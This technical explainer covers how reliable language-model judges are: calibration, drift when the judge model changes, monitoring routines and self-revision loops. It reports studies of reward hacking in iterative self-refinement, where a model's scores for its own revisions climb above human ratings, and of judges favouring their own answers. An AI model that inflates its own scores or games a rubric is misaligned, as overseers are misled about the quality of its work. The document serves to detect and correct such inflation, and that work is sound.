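On questions from the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, the limit was 0.60 for a panel of nine judges and 0.80 for the six current models among them. With 30 questions and a single run by one judge from the nine-judge panel, two systems had to differ by 0.58 to 1.24 points, depending on the benchmark, for the difference to be distinguishable from noise. The median improvement in 60 published comparisons was 0.28 points on the same scale. Most of those comparisons used other test sets, so the contrast is only rough. The 17 that used MT-Bench are a closer match, and all of them found improvements smaller than the detectable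 difference for that benchmark. The nine-judge panel deliberately included a weak judge, which made its limits look worse than those of a sensibly chosen panel.

Better instructions helped too. When the judges used MT-Bench's own prompt, which has a 1-to-10 scale and reference answers for some questions, 3 judges were enough for a reliability of 0.8, instead of 18. A developer with one judge and a vague rubric will therefore probably gain more from improving the rubric than from collecting another thousand questions.

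### Comparing the judge with people

On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement with human labels exceeded kappa by 33.8 to 41.3 points for all 21 judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, agreed with people 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third on this benchmark. That can't be the whole explanation, because it would give

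(0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) ≈ 0.77

The rest of the gap probably comes from ties. The raw figure excludes comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. On RewardBench, where each pair has a better and a worse answer, the average gap was only about 10 points. So a report on a judge should give kappa and explain how it handles ties and unreadable replies.

A judge's ranking also depends on the test set. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench, which records human preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests correctness. A good result on a public benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a judge can check paracetamol doses.

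### Validity differs by criterion

Williams and colleagues tested judges on questions from Rwandan community health workers. Six local clinicians rated answers written by language models and by other clinicians, using 11 criteria and a scale of 1 to 5. When two raters differed by more than one point, they discussed the answer. Five judge models then rated the answers with the same rubric and four examples of human scores. A judge matched the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its average score lay within 0.2 points of theirs.

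Of the five judges, Claude 4.1 Opus did best, matching the clinicians on four of the 11 criteria. GPT-5 was harsher than the clinicians on eight, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was more lenient on eight. An equally weighted average of all five judges' scores matched on one. A weighted average matched on five, but the researchers had chosen the weights to fit the clinicians' scores for these same answers, so it might do worse on new ones. The rule for a match compares only averages, so a judge could meet it while disagreeing with the clinicians about individual answers.

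Every judge failed on demographic bias. The clinicians saw some bias in the answers, but the judges gave nearly every answer a perfect score. The judges would still have scored excellently on a repeat test of this criterion, and agreed with each other, because they kept giving the same score. Across all criteria, the average weighted kappa was 0.53 between two models, 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.22 between a model and a clinician. The models shared a standard that the clinicians didn't, although the clinicians' low agreement with each other also limits how well any judge could match them.

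Some judges rewarded length even though the prompt told them not to. For each standard deviation of extra length, the odds of a higher score rose by a factor of 1.2 for the clinicians and for GPT-5, 2.6 for Claude and 3.4 for Gemini. Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for longer answers in any of their 21 judges, but those judges chose between two answers under a single prompt. A developer has to test for length bias with the loop's own rubric, because revisions often make answers longer.

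HealthBench reports a much better result, with GPT-4.1 matching physicians on all 34 criteria tested. Its criteria were specific yes-no checks, while the Rwandan study used broad ones, such as whether an answer aligns with medical consensus. Williams and colleagues suggest that this contrast may explain the better result, which would fit the evidence for task-specific checks, but they didn't test it.

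### Predicting verdicts without reading the answer

Some criteria are easy to meet and others are hard, so it may be possible to guess a verdict from the criterion alone. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, apply HealthBench's criteria to answers by four other models. They then trained a text classifier to predict Qwen's verdicts from the wording of each criterion, without the question or the answer. The classifier's balanced accuracy was 0.80 to 0.88, compared with 0.50 for random guessing.

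This doesn't prove that the judge ignored the answers. If most answers advise seeing a doctor and few give an exact dose, even a perfect judge's verdicts will be predictable from the criteria. The researchers therefore tested the judge more directly, using pairs of answers that another model wrote, one meeting a criterion and the other violating it. The judge's verdicts changed in the right direction for only 37.7% of 493 pairs and in the wrong direction for 17.8%. Some of the test answers may have been faulty, and Qwen2.5-7B is old and small, so current judges should do better.

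The finding still needs a baseline, which is how often someone would agree with the human labels by giving each check its most common verdict without reading any answers. Suppose people apply two checks to 100 paracetamol answers. They pass 90 answers on "Does the answer give the single dose?" and 20 on "Does the answer mention the lower dose for people under 50 kg?" Someone who always says "yes" to the first check and "no" to the second would agree with them on 90 + 80 = 170 of 200 verdicts, or 85%.

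Kappa doesn't help if the developer pools the checks. The guesser says "yes" half the time and the people 55% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.5, and

κ = (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.70

That would be a respectable result for a real judge, but the guesser's kappa is 0 when calculated separately for each check. So the developer should compute kappa for each check, or at least report how far the judge beats the 85%.

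The reversal test is also easy to copy. You can delete "no more than eight tablets in 24 hours" from an answer that passes, then check whether the verdict on the 24-hour maximum changes to "no" while the other verdicts stay the same.

### What calibration repairs

Calibration needs an anchor set, a fixed set of answers that people have scored. (These anchors are unrelated to the written definitions on a rating scale.) The simplest method calculates the judge's average distance from the human scores on the anchors and subtracts it from every new score:

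corrected score = judge's score − average of (judge's score − human score) on the anchors

Sunkavalli tried this on essays outside the anchor set. Error here is the root-mean-square distance from the human score, averaged over the judges:

| Anchor essays | Error, out of 1,000 points |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| 10 | 167 |
| 30 | 162 |
| 100 | 160 |

Ten essays are enough for most of the improvement. The remaining error comes mainly from disagreements about particular essays, which no single offset can fix. Fitting a straight line instead of a single offset reduced the error to 154 with 100 anchors, while a more flexible method that matched the two score distributions overfitted and had an error of 178.

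The error that remains after calibration matters most near a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600 points, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays before calibration. After calibration with 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so it still misclassified about a quarter of them.

A judge's severity can also depend on how good the essay is. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points too high and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Some of this is a statistical artefact, because the human scores contain errors too. A check with a second human rater confirmed the pattern on two of the four English essay sets, but found no pattern on one and the reverse on the other. A judge that scores weak essays too high and strong essays too low will understate the gain from a good revision.

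Calibration is also specific to the rubric. Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones shifted some judges' scores on the same essays by up to 0.79 of a human standard deviation. A developer who rewords the prompt should therefore score the anchors again.

For yes-no verdicts, calibration can use the share of correct answers passed (s) and the share of flawed answers caught (c). If a share g of the answers is really good, the judge will pass a share P = g × s + (1 − g) × (1 − c). Solving for g gives

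g = (P + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Suppose the judge passes 95% of good answers, catches 70% of flawed ones, and passes 60% of the loop's final answers. Then only about (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) ≈ 46% of those final answers are good. If the 70% came from catching 14 of 20 flawed anchors, catching 16 would have raised the estimate to 53%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that small calibration sets can make estimates unstable in this way, and that a calibration shared between models can fail if the judge makes different errors on each model's answers.

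A judge that catches 70% of flawed first drafts may catch a smaller share of flawed revisions written in response to its feedback, so the anchor set should contain both first drafts and revisions.

Any reported result should include the uncertainty from calibrating the judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides confidence intervals for a corrected estimate. Ordinary intervals treat the judge's verdicts as correct. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), 90% intervals of this kind never contained the true value when the judge was substantially biased.

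### When the judge changes

All this work applies to one version of the judge. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same essays, and the average score changed in every pair by more than chance could explain:

| Change of judge | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
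| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

The first Sonnet update did not predict the size or direction of the next. A loop that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seemed to get much worse at writing. Calibrating each version with its own 100 anchors removed this false decline on average, with a typical error of about 7 points.

Scoring 20 anchor essays with both versions was enough to catch four of the five shifts, each with a probability of at least 86%. The test takes the difference between the two scores for each essay and asks whether the average difference is further from zero than chance would allow. The small Opus shift needed about 100 essays. A standard approximation for the number of anchors, with an 80% chance of detecting a shift and a 5% false-alarm rate, is

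anchors needed ≈ 8 × (standard deviation of the differences / smallest shift that matters)²

In the audit, the standard deviations ranged from 47 to 104 points. With a standard deviation of 60, detecting a 19-point shift takes about 80 essays (8 × (60/19)² ≈ 80).

The average can miss other kinds of damage. Zhang and Yang, whose newer Mistral judge gave 93% of research proposals the same score, distinguish three kinds of change, each with its own remedy:

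| What has changed | What the anchors show | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The zero point | All scores move together and the order stays the same | Recalibrate |
| The order | More answers change places than in two runs of the old judge | Rescore every answer in the comparison |
| The resolution | Most answers get the same score | Don't use the new judge for this task |

They suggest using about 200 calls to tell these cases apart, starting with resolution. Recalibrating the average can't restore an order that has changed, and in their data it removed less than 8% of the disagreement about individual proposals.

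The choice of anchors affects the result. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on a set that included specially constructed good and flawed proposals, but by only 0.11 on ordinary ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Anchors should therefore mostly be answers from real use. They should also come from the loop's own task, because the newer Mistral judge could still tell good code reviews from bad ones.

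Yang and colleagues found no reliable gain in accuracy between successive releases of the MiniMax models, with differences of at most 2.2 percentage points. This is compatible with the large shifts in essay scores because on three of their four datasets the judges chose between two answers, and severity largely cancels out in such a choice. A new version may therefore be just as good at picking the better answer even though the old pass mark no longer suits its scores.

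### Checking again and again without false alarms

Some changes to the judge are unannounced, so the developer has to keep rescoring the anchors. Each check is another chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent checks at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. Li ran a common version of this practice, which repeats a test on the most recent scores whenever a new one arrives. It raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

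In Li's alternative, the monitor starts with a stake of 1 and, for each rescored anchor, bets at fair odds that the judge's distance from the human label has changed. If the judge hasn't changed, the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how often someone looks. This alarm threshold of 20 rises when the monitor tracks several criteria. The method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. A team that checks once a month can get similar protection over a year by using a significance threshold of 0.05/12 ≈ 0.4% for each check.

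Anchors also help show whether the judge or the writer has changed. Their text is fixed, so an update to the writer can't affect their scores. If the loop's scores fall and the anchor scores don't, the answers have probably got worse. If both fall, the judge has changed, and the loop's scores can't show whether the answers have changed too. The anchors must be rescored often enough that a change in the judge shows up in their scores soon after it shows up in the loop's. Otherwise, it will look like a decline in the answers.

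### A monitoring routine

For the paracetamol loop, the routine could look like this:

1. Collect about 60 anchor answers from real use, half first drafts and half revisions, and add a few with serious faults, such as a wrong daily maximum. Have people label every check.
2. Score the set three times with the current judge and with caching off. The differences between runs show how much change is normal.
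3. Save the model version, the date, the exact prompt and every raw reply. Record unreadable replies too. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, the software replaced unreadable first verdicts with a default choice, and nobody could tell afterwards how often this had happened.
4. Score the anchors again every month and before any planned change of model. Look for a collapse onto one score, then for changes in order, and only then at the average.
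5. On each check, count the verdicts that have changed in either direction.
6. Every few months, have people label some new answers from the loop. The anchors can show that the judge has changed, but they can't show that the loop has started to produce a kind of error that the judge misses.

For step 5, an exact McNemar test uses only the verdicts that changed. Suppose that on the check for other products with paracetamol, nine anchors go from "no" to "yes" and one goes from "yes" to "no". If the judge hadn't changed, both directions would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would have probability 2 × (1 + 10)/2¹⁰ ≈ 2%. That is suspicious, though with eight checks one such result will fairly often turn up by chance. The developer should read the ten answers before deciding.

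When a new model will replace both the writer and the judge, it helps to change one at a time. The old judge can score the new writer's answers for a few weeks while the new judge scores the anchors.

### What pinning a version cannot do

Pinning means requesting a specific, dated version of a model instead of whichever is current. This prevents some unplanned changes, but Anand found that only 38.8% of papers that used a model judge to compare systems did so. A provider can still withdraw a pinned model, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4 during Sunkavalli's audit. Every judge in the audit rescored 12 test essays at intervals, so the loss showed up at the next check.

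Scores may also change under the same version name, because changes to the provider's hardware or software might alter the model's output. Norman and colleagues note that hosted models sometimes change without warning. Keeping a downloaded copy of an open-weight model protects against withdrawal and changes to the weights, but updating the software that runs it could still affect the scores.

Freezing the judge does not correct its severity or its blind spots, and its scores still vary from run to run. The answers it receives can also change. If the writer learns from repeated feedback which phrases earn a "yes", the judge's error rate on new answers can rise while every anchor score stays the same.

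## What happens to answers revised against a fixed rubric

To find out whether answers improve as a model revises them to satisfy a judge, people have to score every draft with the rubric the model used. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) ran this experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. Both models are old, but the design tests answer drift more directly than most later work.

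### Five rounds of essay revision

The loop started from 23 personal essays that students had written for college applications. The rubric had four criteria: conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth (how original and well developed the ideas are), details (how vivid the description is) and style (the writer's own voice). Each criterion and the overall score had a scale of 1 to 10, and two scored sample essays illustrated the standard.

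In each round, one copy of the model scored the essay and suggested improvements, and a second copy rewrote the essay in response. Both copies had the rubric, which never changed. Five rounds produced five revised versions of each essay.

The researchers then hired 23 people with a background in the humanities and had three of them score each version with the same rubric. No rater saw two versions from the same series, so none could reward a draft for improving on the last one. The model also scored each version blind.

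With GPT-3.5, the in-loop scores and the human scores started close together. The in-loop scores then climbed and levelled off well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both kept rising only on conventions. On depth, details and style, the human scores stopped improving after the first revision or declined in the last few, while the judge's scores kept rising. Scoring each criterion separately therefore did not stop the judge from giving credit for depth that human readers didn't see.

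GPT-4 did better. Its in-loop scores were also higher than the human scores, but the human scores rose in later rounds. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less prone to the problem, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

The study had no condition without a rubric, so it can't show whether the rubric slowed the drift, made it worse or had no effect. It also used only one kind of text. Its criteria were broad, and a criterion like "depth" requires much more judgment than a specific question like "Does the answer give the 24-hour maximum?"

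### What the judge has already seen

When the same model, GPT-3.5, scored the revised essays with the same rubric but without seeing how they had been produced, its scores stayed close to the human ones.

This result is hard to reconcile with one of the researchers' explanations. They suggest that a model has the same blind spots as author and as judge, so the essays drift toward text that misleads it in both roles. But the blind judge was also GPT-3.5, so such text should have misled it too. The conversation seems a more likely cause. If a judge asks for more vivid details and the next draft has more adjectives, the judge may score it higher because the writer followed its advice.

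Pan and colleagues also varied how much history each role could see:

| Earlier rounds the author sees | Earlier rounds the judge sees | In-loop scores compared with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Clearly higher |
| 3 | 3 | Higher still |
| 1 | 3 | No significant difference |
| 3 | 1 | No significant difference |

The amount of history can't fully explain the inflation, because a judge that saw three rounds inflated its scores only when the author also saw three. The researchers think a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. With only 23 essays in each row, though, a real gap in the last two rows could have failed to reach significance. The evidence for using a blind judge is stronger than the evidence for giving the two roles different histories.

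A judge without access to the earlier drafts should give the score that ends the revision loop, but a judge with access to them can still give the writer detailed feedback.

### Newer models, with and without the checks

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RefineBench*, tested 34 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 difficult problems from 11 fields. The problems include essay questions from the California bar exam and university mathematics. Each has about ten checks, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. The models had up to five attempts, which GPT-4.1 judged. The table gives the share of answers that passed:

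| Model and attempt | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 29.5% | 4.7% |
| Fifth, with no guidance | 31.3% | 4.6% |
| Fifth, with all the checks shown | 75.8% | 48.2% |
| Fifth, with the failed checks pointed out each time | 94.7% | 69.7% |

No model gained more than 2.6 points without guidance. Most stopped revising after three or four attempts, although the great majority of their answers still failed. The models could repair their answers, but they needed the checks to identify what to repair.

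A rubric clearly gives revision a direction. The same checks guided the revision and determined the score, so how far these gains reflect better answers depends on the checks. Experts with doctorates reviewed 854 of them and considered 96.1% appropriate, but that doesn't show what the list omits. When Lee and colleagues revealed only half of the failed checks, the models fixed those and made little progress on the rest. A revision loop with no check for the lower paracetamol dose for people under 50 kg will therefore probably never add it.

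*RefineBench* doesn't settle whether the newer models would inflate their own scores as GPT-3.5 did, because they didn't score themselves and no people rated the successive drafts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of agents that rewrite their own instructions, describes a similar case in which an edit added nothing of substance but still raised the score. One case doesn't show how common the effect is, but it does show that it can still occur in newer loops.

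### Checks for programs that use tools

The best evidence that revising against a rubric can improve an answer's substance comes from code. *RubricRefine* (LeVine, Evers and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that complete a task by writing a short program that calls several tools, such as a flight search and a hotel booking service. Many faulty programs run without an error message but return the wrong result. In one example, the first draft passed "-pool" to the booking tool to exclude hotels with a pool, but the tool accepts no such value. The judge failed the draft for this and suggested removing those hotels after the search. The second draft did so and got full marks.

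The model first writes a rubric from the task and the tools' documentation. Its checks cover four matters:

- whether the program uses the right tools
- whether each call matches the documentation
- whether every value comes from the task or an earlier result
- whether the output has the required form

The rubric stays fixed while the model revises the program, for up to five rounds or until the program scores 10 out of 10. The program runs only after revision ends and succeeds if it returns the correct answer, so a lenient judge can end revision early but can't make a broken program count as a success.

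The table shows average success across seven models on M3ToolEval, a set of tasks that require several tools:

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 62% |
| Revision after free-form self-criticism | 64% |
| Best of five attempts, chosen with a task-specific rubric | 69% |
| Revision after running the program | 74% |
| Revision with one general rubric for all tasks | 78% |
| Revision with a task-specific rubric | 86% |

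Revising against the task-specific rubric gave the best results with every model. For five of the seven models, free-form criticism, the method of Madaan and colleagues, did worse than a single attempt. Using a rubric to choose among five attempts helped much less than using one to revise, so the gain from revision didn't come merely from extra computation. Nearly all of that gain came in the first round.

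Full marks didn't guarantee a working program. When Gemma 4 26B, the smallest model in the test, gave a program 10 out of 10, the program worked 87% of the time. Its lower scores predicted success poorly, but the loop depended only on the top score being informative.

### When the rubric copies a mistake

LeVine and colleagues then damaged the documentation and repeated the test with GPT-4o:

| Documentation | One attempt | Revision with a task-specific rubric |
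|---|---|---|
| Intact | 71.3% | 83.1% |
| Last three quarters of each description removed | 35.2% | 56.0% |
| Parameter names replaced with wrong ones | 60.0% | 42.1% |

Missing text made both methods perform worse, but the rubric kept its advantage because the function signatures, which list the inputs a tool accepts, were still there. Wrong names reversed that advantage, because the model copied them into the rubric as requirements and the loop then rewrote correct calls to match them.

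The same could happen with a dose. If the source document misprinted the daily maximum as twelve tablets instead of eight, a correct draft would fail the check. The model would change eight to twelve, and the judge would pass the answer. The revision would make a safe answer dangerous even though the rubric was clear and the judge perfectly consistent. LeVine and colleagues propose comparing the documentation with the tools' code before generating the rubric, though they haven't tested this. For medical advice, the equivalent is to have a person verify every figure in the rubric before the loop starts.

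### Does checkability explain the contrast?

The results may differ because a judge can check a function call against its documentation but has little to check "depth" against. The essay results offer some support for this, since human and in-loop scores both kept rising only on conventions, where a comma is usually right or wrong. In the tool tasks, the gains were largest where later calls depended on earlier results and there were the most errors to catch. On travel planning, success rose by 41 to 48 points with the four OpenAI models. On API-Bank, where most tasks need only one step, the rubric made no clear difference.

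But the two experiments also used different models, tasks and measures of success, so checkability may not be the only reason. Precise checking wasn't sufficient either. When LeVine and colleagues replaced the judge with a program that compared each call with its documented form, success fell below that of a single attempt. Such a program can check whether a call is well formed but not whether it serves the task.

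A cleaner test would have one model revise the same essays under broad criteria and under specific ones, with people scoring every version. Neither study did this. For now, checkability looks like the best single explanation, provided the checks cover what makes the answer good and the source behind them is correct.

### How judges treat their own answers

A model that judges its own work may also be too kind to it. To measure this, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models answer prompts and then judge everyone's answers against yes-or-no checks. They looked only at failed checks and counted how often the judge passed them anyway:

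self-preference ratio = share of its own failed checks that a judge passes / average share for unrelated models

If a judge wrongly passes 15% of the checks that its own answers fail and 10% of the checks that unrelated models' answers fail, the ratio of the two rates is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Dividing by the rate for other models keeps a generally lenient judge from appearing to favor itself.

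For two of the three benchmarks, a program could establish the correct verdict. IFEval has instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench has programming problems with tests that the code must pass. The third was HealthBench, where the reference was a majority vote of five models. The table shows five of the judges, and a dagger marks ratios whose 95% confidence interval includes 1:

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
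|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47† | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30† | 5.97 | 1.00† |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98† | 1.78 | 0.93† |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83† | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12† | 1.34 | 0.71 |

Even a check with a definite answer doesn't prevent self-preference. GPT-5's ratio of 20 doesn't show how often it passed its own failing code, because the ratio can be large simply because the rate for other models is very low. Strong models might also make subtler mistakes that are harder for any judge to spot, so Pombal and colleagues compared answers of similar difficulty. GPT-5's ratio stayed above 7 in three of the four difficulty bands and dropped to zero in the easiest.

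On HealthBench, GPT-5 rated itself about 4.6 points out of 100 too high, after the researchers allowed for its general leniency. Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by 10.9 points. Self-preference doesn't explain all of that, since Qwen3 30B, an unrelated model, overrated the same answers by 4.9 points. The bias was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy. It was also stronger on criteria that deduct points for a fault, which is another reason to word every criterion so that meeting it is good.

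### The effect of a label

Some apparent self-preference may come from differences in quality, because a better model's answers merit higher scores from any judge, including the model itself. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed another complication, writing style, by having ten models each pick 20 story elements that would work well together from a list of 200. All the models chose from the same sentences, so a judge couldn't recognize its own phrasing. The models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence.

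Seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. This advantage shrank to 0.003 points, effectively zero, when the researchers adjusted for selection quality and judge severity and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

In a second experiment, the prompt described each selection, sometimes falsely, as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Selections labeled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on average, and who had actually chosen them made no significant difference. Six judges both raised scores for work labeled as their own and lowered scores for work labeled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 did only the first, and GPT-5.5 did only the second.

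Chae and colleagues repeated the labelling test with research proposals, after another model had made their style more uniform. On a scale of 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. So a label's effect may depend on the criterion, rather than simply making a judge more generous.

The two studies of self-preference are compatible. The judges in Pombal and colleagues' study read complete answers, which contain habits of style and reasoning that a model might recognize or fail to question, while a set of story elements contains hardly any. A self-evaluation loop can have both problems, because asking a model to "score your previous answer" labels the answer as the model's own, and the answer also contains the model's habits. The label is easy to leave out, since the prompt can present the text as "an answer to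 the question below".

### Choosing a judge for the loop

A developer can have the model score its own draft in the same conversation, send the draft to a fresh copy of the same model, or send it to a model from another family.

Scoring in the same conversation is the weakest choice. The conversation includes the judge's earlier feedback and shows whose draft it is, and in the essay experiment this arrangement produced the inflated scores. Using a fresh copy of the model removes both problems and takes little extra compute. It doesn't remove self-preference, though. Pombal and colleagues gave their judges no authorship labels or earlier drafts, and many still favored their own answers.

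A judge from a different model family should share fewer blind spots with the writer. How much this helps a revision loop seems to depend on the checks. LeVine and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write programs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge them, and 86.1% succeeded, compared with 85.2% when GPT-4.1 did both. The difference is well within the noise of the three trials. If GPT-4.1 had mostly been confirming its own mistakes, an outside judge should have done noticeably better. When the checks are specific and the documentation is reliable, a fresh copy of the writer may be a good enough judge.

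Pan and colleagues never used a different model as the judge, so the essay experiment can't show whether one would have helped. A different model is the safer choice for criteria such as tone or depth, where the judge has little to rely on besides the answer itself.

However, a judge from another model family isn't necessarily better. On the LiveCodeBench checks, the accuracy of Pombal and colleagues' judges ranged from 46% for Gemma 3 4B to 97% for GPT-5. A judge that can't read code is no improvement, even if it is unbiased. The developer should check which candidate judge passes fewer of the writer's own flawed answers, because a judge can be accurate on average and still be lenient toward one writer.

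Another option is to have a panel of models judge the answer. In Pombal and colleagues' test on IFEval, a majority vote among five models from different families was at least as accurate as its members and reduced self-preference without eliminating it. The quality of the members mattered more than their variety. Five judges require five times as many calls as one, so it makes sense to save the panel for the final draft or for criteria related to harm.

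### Revising the instructions

A rubric can also guide changes to the instructions that produce an answer. Rao and Callison-Burch had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, write peer reviews of ten scientific papers. Gemini-3-Flash graded the reviews with ten checks, one of which penalized misrepresenting the paper. A language model then used the checks the reviews had failed to rewrite the instructions.

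| Instructions | Score from Gemini-3-Flash | Score from GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | – |
| One vague line | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| After one revision | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Written by an expert | 0.82 | 0.78 |

One revision raised the first judge's score by 0.38 but the second judge's by only 0.16. Part of the difference may be chance, because the second judge graded newly written reviews. The rest could be because the first judge's feedback shaped the new instructions, which then suited that judge better. Both judges still scored the revised instructions higher than the vague line. Neither result shows that the revised instructions are better than the expert's, because the scores are close and there were only ten papers.

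The experiment can't conclusively separate changes in substance from changes in presentation, because no person graded the reviews and the second judge used the same checks. Some reviews still misrepresented facts after the revision, which is a concern because such a mistake can matter more in a peer review than several points of style.

### Expert feedback and the model's own ideas

In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026) had people judge revised answers. Finance professionals compared three model-written answers to questions about companies, voted for the best and explained what would improve it. A language model then revised the winning answers using either the written criticism or only the votes and the competing answers. With the second method, the model had to infer what a better answer would contain. This is close to revision by the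 model alone, although the votes still showed which answer experts preferred.

Another 100 professionals rated the original and both revisions for 50 questions, without knowing which was which:

| Version | Average rating, 1 to 10 |
|---|---|
| Original | 6.87 |
| Revised with experts' criticism | 7.33 |
| Revised with votes only | 7.29 |

On average, both kinds of revision beat the original by a statistically significant margin, and the difference between them was negligible. But the original was still the best version for 18 of the 50 questions, compared with 22 for the criticism-based revision and 10 for the vote-based one.

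The weakest answers gained up to 4 points after revision, while those originally rated 9 or 10 lost 2.2 on average. Chance probably explains part of the loss. Each answer had about ten ratings with a standard deviation of roughly 2, so its average was uncertain by about 2/√10 ≈ 0.6 points. A very high average was probably somewhat inflated by chance, so the revised answer would tend to be rated lower even if its quality hadn't changed. But Ling and colleagues also found that unnecessary restructuring had made some strong answers less specific.

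The answers were revised only once, without a self-evaluation loop, so the result can't show how scores drift over several rounds. It does give a practical reason to stop early, because an answer that already passes its checks has little to gain from another round and could get worse.

### Superficial changes and lost content

In the finance study, many of the changes concerned form. Revision with experts' criticism changed tables in 84 to 92% of answers and summaries in 74 to 81%, depending on which model had written the original. Such changes can help readers. Many of the professionals had asked for clearer headings and tables, and five years of profit margins are easier to read in a table. But nobody checked the facts in the revised answers, and Ling and colleagues warn that comparing three versions side by side may draw attention to layout. The higher ratings therefore show that readers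 liked the revisions, but a revision they liked could still contain a new error.

In the essay experiment, raters saw grammar and punctuation improve throughout, while the ideas and descriptions stopped improving or got worse. In the tool tasks, by contrast, a change that only made the program easier to read could not have raised the success rate.

Long research reports fall somewhere in between. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, describes a system whose editor revised reports without seeing the benchmarks' rubrics. The first two columns give the scores on those benchmarks, which mostly measure content. In the last column, 50 means that an automatic judge found the edited report exactly as readable as the unedited one:

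| Rounds of editing | DeepResearchBench II | ResearchRubrics | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.87 | 85.91 | – |
| 1 | 55.15 | 85.18 | 50.42 |
| 2 | 55.68 | 86.87 | 53.33 |
| 3 | 58.38 | 86.00 | 53.96 |

Readability improved in every round. The content scores dipped after the first, and by the third only one was clearly higher. The question sets are small, so the differences may be noise, but editing seems to improve readability more reliably than content.

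Revision can also remove good content. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) tested five research agents that revised their reports after reflecting on them or receiving feedback on content or format. According to the LongCat report, a revision could satisfy the new feedback but damage coverage or citations that had been sound. A judge can catch such losses only by applying the whole rubric to every draft. For example, a third revision of the dose answer might add the lower dose for people under 50 kg but drop the warning about cold remedies to stay within five sentences. A loop that rechecks only the criteria the last draft failed would record this as an improvement.

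## Testing whether a higher score means a better answer

A loop's own scores can't settle whether its answers have improved, because the conversation or the polish of later drafts may have influenced the judge. To find out, a developer can run the loop on about 100 typical questions and then examine the drafts outside it:

1. Save every draft, with the score it received in the loop.
2. Remove anything that reveals a draft's place in the series, shuffle the drafts, and have a blind judge score each one with the same rubric.
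3. Check the first and last drafts against the source for errors and omissions, without using the rubric.
4. Run the loop again from the same first drafts, but let the reviser change only wording and format. This is the wording-only control.
5. Show people the first and last drafts for a sample of questions, in random order and without labels. Ask which is more correct and complete, and ask separately which is easier to read.

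Blind scoring matters because even a short note about an answer's history can change its score. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a low earlier score. Seven of the eight models scored the same texts lower in this condition, GPT-4.1 by 0.41 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 0.71. But in the essay experiment by Pan and colleagues, scores given within the conversation were too high. Because the direction of the error is hard to predict, a developer can't correct for it with a fixed deduction.

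Asking the judge to ignore the history may not help. On one summary, GPT-4.1's score fell by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.46 with a warning to disregard the history note, and 0.63 with step-by-step reasoning. A warning did help in a separate test, where the model sorted marketing messages into categories, but it is simpler to leave out the history, including phrases in the draft such as "Here is the improved version". Mixing in some answers already known to be right or wrong, as *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) does, also helps to check that the judge uses the scale sensibly.

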